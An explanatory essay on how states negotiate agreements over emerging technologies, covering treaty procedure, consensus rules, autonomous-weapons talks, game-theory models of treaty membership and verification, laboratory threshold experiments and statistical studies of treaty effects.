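# International agreements on emerging technologies: how summits, working groups and treaty talks have been organised, how often they succeeded, and why states join

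## How governments negotiate over a new technology, and what counts as success

In international agreements on technology, governments promise not to develop, possess, transfer or use something, or to do so only within limits. An agreement not to do one of these things, or not to use a technology in a stated way, is a *negotiated prohibition*. European powers signed agreements in 1868, 1899 and 1907, and again between the world wars, on exploding bullets, poison gas, bombing from the air, submarines and warships. Since 1945 governments have negotiated over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines, biotechnology, cyberspace and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Negotiated prohibitions are uncommon. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call arms control the exception among states that compete in weapons, because it requires rivals to coordinate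 and trust one another.

### What an agreement can restrict, and how firmly

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts agreements by the stage at which they restrict a technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) applies at the earliest stage, since it is meant to keep the technology behind nuclear weapons from spreading. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions do not restrict access to the underlying technology, but they forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Limitation treaties such as New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed production up to a ceiling. Other agreements restrict only use in war, and sometimes only one kind of use. The 1907 Hague Convention prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities from the air, but armies could still build and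 fly bombers. An agreement can also restrict a weapon at more than one stage. The 1995 protocol on laser weapons forbids both the use and the transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, though it does not limit a laser's power.

Research is the least common target of agreements on new technology. Lamberth and Scharre point out that none of the agreements of 1868 to 1936 was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Governments instead restricted which weapons militaries could build and how they could use aircraft and submarines.

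Agreements also differ in legal force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty, and a protocol or pact can be one. Parties must carry out a treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it.

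A *political commitment* is not legally binding. One example is the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted at a summit in September 2024. Russia's delegation said at the time that it was simply a declaration. Governments sometimes settle for a political commitment after planning something stronger. They first planned the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms to negotiate a binding instrument, but agreed only on a political programme of action.

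Lamberth and Scharre think an agreement's legal form makes little difference to its success. They note that armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits missile exports, has had some success. They argue that states comply because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind, although a written text helps each side know what the other expects. As they also explain, the gas example is imperfect because the pre-war ban covered only gas from projectiles, and Germany's first large chlorine attack came from canisters. Governments also do not choose the legal form at random. If they reserve binding treaties for the promises they most doubt their rivals will keep, treaties will seem less effective than informal deals even where being legally binding helps.

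### The life of an agreement

A subject has to reach an agenda before governments can negotiate over it. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who both work in the UN's disarmament office, write in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that emerging issues often go first to groups of government experts, then to wider debate in the General Assembly.

The next step is the *negotiating mandate*, the decision that sets what a body may negotiate, by when, and whether the result is to be legally binding. A single word in a mandate can matter a great deal. In October 2026 a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a mandate for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The forum was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols whose parties decide by consensus.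 The proposed terms were fifteen negotiating days in each of two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A protocol would be a treaty, and so legally binding. In November, states kept the 2028 target but left open whether the outcome would be legally binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

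Drafting usually starts from a draft text from the chair. Delegates rely on "agreed language", wording that an earlier meeting accepted by consensus and that they can reuse without reopening the argument.

States then adopt the text, which fixes its wording but does not by itself bind any of them. Under the Vienna Convention, adoption at an international conference requires a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Elsewhere, every state that helped to draw up the text must consent to its adoption.

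For most multilateral treaties, a state that signs must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. To become legally bound by the treaty as a whole, a signatory must ratify it. Its government obtains whatever approval the constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal instrument with the treaty's official keeper, which for many treaties is the UN Secretary-General. Approval at home has no international effect without the deposit, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). There is generally no deadline for ratification, so some states sign and never ratify. The *ratification gap* is the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. A state that did not sign can usually join in one step, by accession. A *state party* is a state legally bound by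 the treaty through ratification or accession.

A treaty enters into force when it meets a condition set in its text. The condition can be easy to meet. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed only six accessions, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by every state listed in its annex, so any one of those states can keep it from taking effect.

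Parties to many arms treaties hold review conferences, where they assess the treaty and try to agree on further steps. A failed review does not end the treaty. The NPT conferences of 2015 and 2022 closed without an agreed document on substance, and the title of the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) indicates that disputes blocked progress again in 2026. A party can withdraw only as the treaty's own clauses or the general law of treaties allow. If withdrawals leave fewer parties than the treaty needed to enter into force, it continues for those that remain, unless its text provides otherwise.

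### Four formats

Who takes part in these steps, and who can stop them, depends on the format of the talks.

| Format | Who takes part | Who can block | Whom the outcome binds | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | States the host invites; all members at a UN summit | Usually no single state, though any can decline to endorse the text | Nobody, legally | The host government or UN staff |
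| Expert or open-ended working group | A small group of government experts, or all UN members | Usually any participant | Nobody; the group studies, drafts and recommends | A chair, with UN staff |
| Standing consensus forum | A fixed membership, or the parties to a framework treaty | Any member, often on procedure too | States that ratify the treaty it produces | A rotating or elected chair, with UN staff |
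| Stand-alone treaty conference | States willing to negotiate | More than a third of those voting, under a two-thirds rule | States that ratify the treaty | The host government or UN staff |

Members of a UN group of governmental experts formally advise the Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman observe that such groups have come to work as negotiations between governments, and that a single expert's objection has sometimes prevented a report on substance. A UN working group is called "open-ended" because any UN member can attend, not because it has no end date. How such a group decides depends on its mandate. The General Assembly told a group on cybersecurity to act by consensus, but asked a group on nuclear disarmament only to use its "best endeavours" to reach general agreement.

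The best-known standing forum is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 member states. The UN provides its secretariat, interpreters and security, but the conference is not a UN body. In *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (2019), Cartagena, a Spanish diplomat who served there, traces it to a ten-nation committee that four powers set up in 1959. Cartagena also shows how much its negotiations depend on the annual programme of work. Until the mid-1990s the programme was a timetable. Members then began to use it to set mandates for negotiations, which they must agree by consensus every year before negotiations can start. In 1998 a group on fissile material, the explosive core of nuclear weapons, worked for three weeks before the session ended. Members could not agree on a programme the following year, and the group never resumed.

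A stand-alone conference can allow a vote when states fail to reach consensus. Before Norway convened one on landmines in September 1997, it announced draft rules that provided for a two-thirds vote in such cases. But opponents can stay away. In 2017 a UN conference that allowed voting adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took part.

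### The consensus rule

Under a *consensus rule*, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, because a government can dislike a text and still let it pass. It can record its reservations in an explanation of position, or go further and dissociate itself from the result. Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from a UN framework on managing ammunition, so the report of the talks recorded the framework as adopted "without a vote" instead of "by consensus".

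Decision-making by consensus spread in the 1960s, when decolonisation brought many new states into diplomacy. According to Cartagena, it protected the newcomers on sensitive security matters and assured larger powers that a majority could not simply outvote them. There is also a practical argument for consensus, because a disarmament plan is hard to carry out if the armed states reject it. This may be why governments often choose not to vote even when they could. The rules of the NPT review conference permit a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour pause, but its members have never adopted a decision this way, since most regard an outcome without consensus as politically weak.

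Critics reply that the rule gives every state a veto. Ebo and Prizeman note that it also lets several governments hide behind the one that objects. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, counted 98 states in favour of one in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the CCW's 128 parties nevertheless failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one. States can also object on procedure. Russia had stalled the same meeting over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

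One proposed remedy is to redefine consensus. *Breaking the ice in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, would define it as "general agreement" after a serious effort to meet the minority's objections. Some delegates tried something similar in March 2013, at the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional arms. When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text, these delegates argued that support was overwhelming enough to count as consensus. The conference president ruled that it was not. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

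### Four measures of success, and what a success rate counts

People who call an agreement a success may mean any of four things. *Adoption* means that states agreed on a text. *Participation* refers to which states joined, and *compliance* refers to whether those states kept their promises. *Effect* is how the world differs from what it would have been without the agreement.

Suppose that only three states can build a beam weapon that disables satellites. A conference adopts a ban, which 110 states sign and 88 ratify, leaving a ratification gap of 20 percent, but none of the three joins. Adoption has succeeded, and participation looks respectable by number of members. Compliance is perfect because no member could have built the weapon, so the ban has no effect, at least for now. Suppose instead that there had been no conference, and that the three states had quietly stopped because one another's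 tests alarmed them. Satellites would be much safer, even without a treaty. Something similar has happened. Lamberth and Scharre cite the restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union in deploying anti-satellite weapons, which rested on no formal agreement.

Scholars who study bans tend to discount the first two measures. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, doubts that a ban counts as successful if most states ratify it but the states that produce or use the weapon do not. CNAS's own test is whether states restrained their behaviour, and it allows for partial success. This is closer to what most people care about, but it does not distinguish restraint caused by a ban from restraint with other causes. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities, which would have looked like compliance, but Lamberth and Scharre attribute his restraint to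 fear of retaliation and not to the legal prohibition.

A success rate depends on which negotiations are counted. The UN Secretary-General is the official keeper of more than 550 multilateral treaties, but a list of these would show an adoption rate of 100 percent because it leaves out talks that ended without a text. Including failed talks requires deciding what counts as an attempt. The conferences on the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2012 and March 2013 both ended without agreement before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote, which could count as one success in one attempt or one in three. The Conference on Disarmament is even harder to classify. Its members have failed to agree on a programme of work in nearly every year since the mid-1990s, which could count as one long failure, more than twenty failures, or none if only talks with a mandate qualify.

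Whether an agreement counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 restrained the two superpowers for years and then collapsed, so both would have counted as successes in 2000 but would not now. The small-arms conference of 2001 could be classed as a success or a failure, because governments initially had a treaty in mind but adopted a political programme instead.

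## Why states join or refuse: theory and laboratory experiments

No government has to join a treaty, and no world authority can force a member to keep one. A ban therefore lasts only if governments think belonging is worthwhile. Economists call an agreement *self-enforcing* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given what the others would do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used game theory to study which treaties could meet this condition. Much of the later work on treaty design is an attempt to overcome the limits he found.

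### Why three states can keep a treaty that a hundred cannot

Barrett gave a simpler version of the argument in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Suppose a hundred identical states could each develop a technology that endangers everyone. A state that holds back gives up 2.5 units of benefit, and its restraint is worth 1 unit to every state, including itself. A state that held back alone would lose 2.5 units to gain 1, so none holds back, although each would be 97.5 units better off if all did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

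Suppose the states now sign a treaty whose members decide jointly what to do and always keep their word, while each outsider does what is best for itself. With only two members, both would do better to abandon restraint, because each would lose 2.5 from it and gain only 2. With three or more members, the group benefits from restraint.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
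| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3, because the other three carry on |
| 100 | 97.5 | 99, because the other ninety-nine carry on |

The treaty settles at three members. None of the three leaves, because the treaty would then end and the state that left would lose half a unit. A fourth state gets 3 units outside and would get only 1.5 inside, so it stays out. In a treaty of a hundred, every member could gain 1.5 units by leaving. The other ninety-nine could threaten to dissolve the treaty in response, but each would have to give up 96.5 units to punish one state. Barrett considers this threat empty, because diplomats can always meet again and agree to carry on. Members therefore keep leaving until only three remain, and the hundred states together gain about 3 percent of what they would have gained if all had exercised restraint.

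In this version of the model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. If restraint cost 99.5 units instead of 2.5, nobody would gain until all hundred states had joined, and none would then have a reason to leave. Yet each would be only half a unit better off than with no treaty. Barrett concludes that large numbers of states can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

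Barrett built the model for goods from which nobody can exclude anyone else, such as the ozone layer. It fits weapons bans, where one state's restraint may simply help its rival, less well than bans on something that endangers everybody, such as an engineered germ that could escape from a laboratory. The states in the model are also identical, whereas many members of a weapons treaty, like those of the imagined ban on beam weapons, could not have built the weapon anyway. A weapons treaty with a hundred members therefore does not refute the model.

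### Clauses and trade rules that change the choice

If the treaty in the example could enter into force only once all hundred states had ratified it, a state that refused would get nothing instead of 97.5 units, so it would ratify. But if one state did refuse, the other ninety-nine would still do better to rewrite this minimum-participation clause than to abandon the treaty. A few treaties do carry the threat of collapse. According to *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a plant-protection agreement for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, with 22 signatories, ends automatically if its membership falls too low. Barrett points out that most treaties attract more parties than their minimum, and infers that the clause usually helps states to coordinate but does little to stop free riding.

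Coordination becomes valuable once members can penalise outsiders. Suppose that treaty members restrict trade with every non-member, and that each side loses 0.05 units for every broken trade link. A state that joins when nobody else has done so loses 1.5 units on restraint and 4.95 on trade with the ninety-nine outsiders. If everyone else has joined, staying out saves the 1.5 units but loses 4.95 on trade. Joining is the better choice only if at least 65 other states have joined.

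The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game with two stable outcomes: nobody joins or everybody does. All the states prefer the second, but a government that moves too early bears the cost alone. If a minimum-participation clause delays the treaty and its trade restrictions until 66 states have ratified, a government can ratify early without risk, and once the treaty is in force the remaining states want to join.

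Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, analysed this kind of linkage and tested it in a laboratory. Players voted on whether to tie trade to a common project. In one version a single vote imposed the link on the whole group, while in another the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups attempted linkage more often under the single-vote rule but coordinated less reliably. The majority rule gave better results overall, especially when the gains from trade were small compared with the gains from the common project.

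The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the standard real case, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and bans trade in them between parties and non-parties. Nearly every country belongs. Osmani and Tol observe that the basic model, without trade measures, cannot explain such high membership. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner's finding that, because of the trade restriction, early adoption by some countries caused others to follow. They see a similar design in the convention on oil pollution from ships. Coastal states had reason to turn away tankers that did not meet the new technical standard, and each additional port that did so made the standard more attractive to shipowners.

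Montreal was also an easy case in one respect. Barrett himself argues that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The negotiators still had to win over poorer countries with payments and keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The trade ban helped with both, but they did not need it to persuade a major power to give up something it badly wanted to keep.

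That limits how far other negotiators can copy the design. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable measure against outsiders, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work there might lack credibility and legitimacy. Outsiders can also retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus, who proposed a "climate club" with tariffs against non-members, assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg do not find that promise credible. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the weapons treaty most like Montreal, because it limits trade in certain chemicals with non-members. If states build a weapon at home from ordinary components, there may be little trade to restrict.

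### When a rival can cheat in secret

In Barrett's model, everyone can see who is holding back, but governments that negotiate over weapons often cannot. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and that rivals could in principle agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, and they ask why states so often refuse.

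In their model, one state might arm, and another watches it and can respond with a costly action, such as sanctions, a military strike or weapons of its own. In each period the watching state either takes this action or offers a settlement of their dispute. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. If an attempt to arm fails, the state can try again. Under a deal, the arming state promises not to try to arm, and the watching state offers better terms in return. If either breaks the deal and the other finds out, they go back to arming or fighting.

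Some deals need no inspections, because spies and satellites see enough. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal of this type, which in slightly simplified notation is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. G is how much better off the state is with the new weapon than under punishment for a failed attempt. The discount factor δ shrinks this gain a little because it comes one period later. The left-hand side is what a cheat can expect to lose. S is the total surplus the deal creates for both sides, and so the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat forfeits this reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapon, or if it fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ.

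With a discount factor of 0.9, a 0.1 chance of arming in each period, a cost of 0.05, a surplus of 0.5 and a gain from arming of 3, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05, or 0.22. The expected loss is 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.22 when τ is about 0.43. The watching state therefore needs about a 43 percent chance of noticing an attempt in each period. At that rate, a state that cheated every period would still have about one chance in five of arming before its rival noticed. The required chance is sensitive to the stakes. It rises to 65 percent if the gain is 4 instead of 3, and falls to 16 percent if the surplus is 1 instead of 0.5.

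Coe and Vaynman draw several conclusions from the condition. A country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than a beginner, because its secret effort would succeed sooner. A limit of a hundred warheads is easier to police than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and does not look like a civilian product.

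If spies and satellites do not see enough, the deal needs inspections, and these create a new danger. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the *transparency–security trade-off*: inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that endanger the inspected state. A deal with inspections must therefore meet an additional condition:

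1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what the watching state could expect from a conflict after its inspectors had been inside the other state. N is what the other state could expect once armed, and V is what it could expect if the deal collapsed before it had armed. The left-hand side is the total the two states could get by breaking the deal openly, one by striking and the other by expelling the inspectors and racing to arm. The right-hand side is the total available to divide. If the left-hand side is larger, no settlement can satisfy both governments.

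Extending the earlier example shows how tight this condition may be. With a discount factor of 0.9, there are 10 units to divide. Suppose the watching state expects 8.5 units from a conflict without inspections, and the other state expects 1 unit if unarmed and 4 if armed. The condition then holds only while W is below about 8.76, so the deal becomes impossible if inspections improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict by more than about a quarter of a unit.

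The trade-off is more severe for some activities and countries than for others. Plants that produce fissile material are large, slow and few in number, so inspectors need to visit only a few sites. But turning the material into a weapon is quick, and a state could do it on many military bases and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspections are less of a security risk for a country with a free press and privately owned factories than for one where the army runs the plants and the government hides the state of the economy. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to ease the problem, along with trusted outside inspectors who report only whether a state has complied. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later made a related comparison of whole technologies.

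Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that, without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out even though it has no arming to conceal, because its rival already expects it to arm. It refuses inspections to protect its position in a conflict, so a refusal is poor evidence that a state is hiding a weapon.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. After the American invasion, investigators established that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq had nevertheless kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, relying heavily on the historical work of Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear that inspections would endanger the regime. The United States was supporting plots against Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The most disputed sites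 were his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam himself. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between showing compliance and protecting the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and there would have been no war.

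Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because a government could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft to military use. Inspections could have worked, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of it, Britain's promise to help defend France would have lost its value. The Americans worried about what Japan might discover through inspections in the Philippines.

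In two Cold War cases, the weapons under negotiation stayed similar while the means of checking compliance changed. Talks on freezing strategic arms failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman credit to the spy satellites introduced in the meantime. Satellites could not adequately monitor the mobile missiles at issue in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks. In the 1980–1983 round, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology. In the 1985–1987 round, it suggested access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and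 incompetence, and the two sides went on to agree the treaty.

Together these rivalries account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that they mattered but not how often the trade-off prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differed in period, weapon and type of state, rather than drawing them from a list of all attempts at arms control. Only such a list could show how often rivals fail to agree even though checking would be safe and easy. The cases also allow other explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and a leader who wanted a treaty for other reasons might well have come to see inspections as harmless.

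Iraq fits the trade-off well but the model less neatly, because the players in the model know one another's situation, including how much inspections would hurt. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, American officials were largely unaware of how dangerous inspections looked from Baghdad, so the war may owe as much to this misunderstanding as to the trade-off. The account of the navies is the most convincing, because the same governments in the same years limited the one force they could watch from outside but failed to limit the others.

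### High compliance and shallow promises

If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals mostly sign agreements that neither would gain much by breaking. High compliance is then to be expected, and is weak evidence of whether a treaty could hold a state to a promise that goes against its interests. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument in 1996, in response to the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The Chayeses held that states generally keep their treaties because they have learned to do so from international law, not because they fear punishment. According to Barrett, they pointed out that few treaties authorise sanctions, that members seldom use them, and that they rarely work anyway.

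Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance is high but explained it differently. They argued that governments avoid deep commitments, which would require them to act very differently than they otherwise would, because they are unable or unwilling to enforce them. Suppose two rivals agree to build no more than a hundred missiles each when neither had planned to build more than ninety. Both will comply without any sanctions, and the treaty will have had no effect. A limit of twenty would save both money, but each would be tempted to build more, and someone would have to punish violations.

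The absence of punishment is consistent with states complying out of either fear of retaliation or respect for law, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The Chayeses' observation that most treaty texts contain no sanctions is harder to reconcile with fear of retaliation, but states can fear the retaliation that Lamberth and Scharre emphasise even if no treaty clause provides for it.

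Barrett thinks both sides neglect the decision to join. He grants the Chayeses their main point by assuming that every member complies, and the treaty in the hundred-state example still ends up with three members. Respect for law can lead a government to comply with a treaty it has signed, but the law does not oblige it to sign. He also does not accept that weak enforcement among members is the main obstacle to deep cooperation. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters states from leaving will also deter cheating. This argument depends on members being able to see what the others do. A state that leaves a treaty announces it, but one that cheats may go undetected for years, so arms treaties need to deal with compliance separately.

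Settling the argument would require measuring each treaty's effect, which historians can only estimate. This is one reason economists have turned to experiments, where they can vary one feature of the problem and keep the rest fixed.

### Games with a danger point

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to twenty poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip in the pool paid every group member €0.05, regardless of who contributed it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost an additional sum, €15 in the basic version. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding. The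 instructions did not mention climate change.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number between 100 and 200 that a computerised wheel picked after everyone had contributed. The loss was either exactly €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss | Average contribution per group | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 chips | Eight avoided the loss |
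| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 chips | All ten avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 chips | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 chips | None avoided it |

Cooperation collapsed when students were uncertain about the threshold for disaster, but not when they were uncertain only about its size. The payments explain why. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, a student who expects the other nine to give fifteen each can save €6 by giving nothing, but then loses €15 along with everyone else, so the group only has to coordinate. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. Each chip also pays every student 5 cents, so a student who gives a €1 chip gets back only 20 cents, and no selfish player gives one. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten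 students together, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

The students were more generous than this reasoning implies, since selfish players would have contributed nothing under an uncertain threshold. More than a third gave exactly ten chips, the cheap ones, but contributions were not enough to reach the threshold. When the threshold was certain, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was uncertain, they proposed higher group totals, but about four in five contributed less than they had pledged. The pledges resembled political commitments, and people kept them when it was already in their interest.

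The same arithmetic limits how much uncertainty cooperation can survive, because buying an expensive chip pays for itself only if the threshold lies within a range of about sixteen chips or less. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. No group escaped the loss when the threshold could lie anywhere between 140 and 160, a range of twenty chips, but four in ten groups did when it could lie anywhere between 145 and 155.

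Later work with a different game supports the main finding but shows a smaller effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested 240 students and staff at an Australian university in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay in up to $4 in each of ten rounds, so players could see and react to what the others did. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance, compared with almost none in the Magdeburg game. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, had likewise found that every group succeeded with a known threshold and that uncertainty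 generally made groups do worse.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that the threshold lay between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions. The chance of escape also rose, to 61 percent, but with only ten groups per version this increase could be due to luck. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, did not improve the chance of escape. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe, though doing so would have cost each player about $2 more than an equal share of $120.

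If governments behave in the same way, they need to know fairly exactly what would cause a disaster, but they do not need to agree on how bad it would be. Barrett and Dannenberg mention space debris, which could make an orbit unusable if it passed a critical amount that nobody knows precisely. For most new weapons, it is hard even to say what to measure. Fear of a common catastrophe may get such a subject onto the agenda and into declarations without persuading any government to restrain itself.

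Experiments with students playing for money are good evidence that the rules of a game affect cooperation. The experimenters assigned students to different versions of the same game, almost always at random, so the type of people playing does not explain the differences in cooperation. When students who have practised the game and can talk about targets still fail, the incentives are probably a serious obstacle for diplomats too. The success of groups with a known threshold is weaker evidence that governments would succeed. A government answers to a parliament, an army and an electorate, and may not agree within itself on what it stands to lose. It can also delay, make threats or offer a concession on another subject, none of which the students could do.

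The players in these games were also equals. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others with unequal players. For the first three of ten rounds, the software made three poor players in each group pay the maximum and three rich players pay nothing. Once players could choose their own payments, the rich still paid much less than the poor. When players could also announce what they intended to give, groups avoided disaster far more often, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. But the computer showed everyone's payments after the fact in Magdeburg and after each round in Australia, so no player in either experiment could cheat in secret the way a state with a hidden weapons programme can.

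## What statistics on treaties show

Statisticians can study real governments instead of students, but governments choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far and covers treaties of every kind. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the work, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact.

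### What the pooled studies add up to

Poirier told Nautilus in an interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. Those studies covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction.

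Some results linked treaties to worse outcomes. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, highlights the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which does not deal with children, was linked to less child labour.

The team also compared four features of treaty design. Transparency mechanisms make members share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, and complaint mechanisms settle grievances. Enforcement mechanisms allow a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without it, perhaps because a trading partner can withdraw the benefits from a member that cheats.

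For weapons, the enforcement finding is weaker than it sounds. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in the study that had an enforcement mechanism:

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, together | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding depends on comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others. No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the study contains no direct evidence of how enforcement affects arms control. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without an enforcement mechanism. That may be true of weapons treaties, but it is an extrapolation from other fields. The review also left out treaties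 between only two countries, including SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START.

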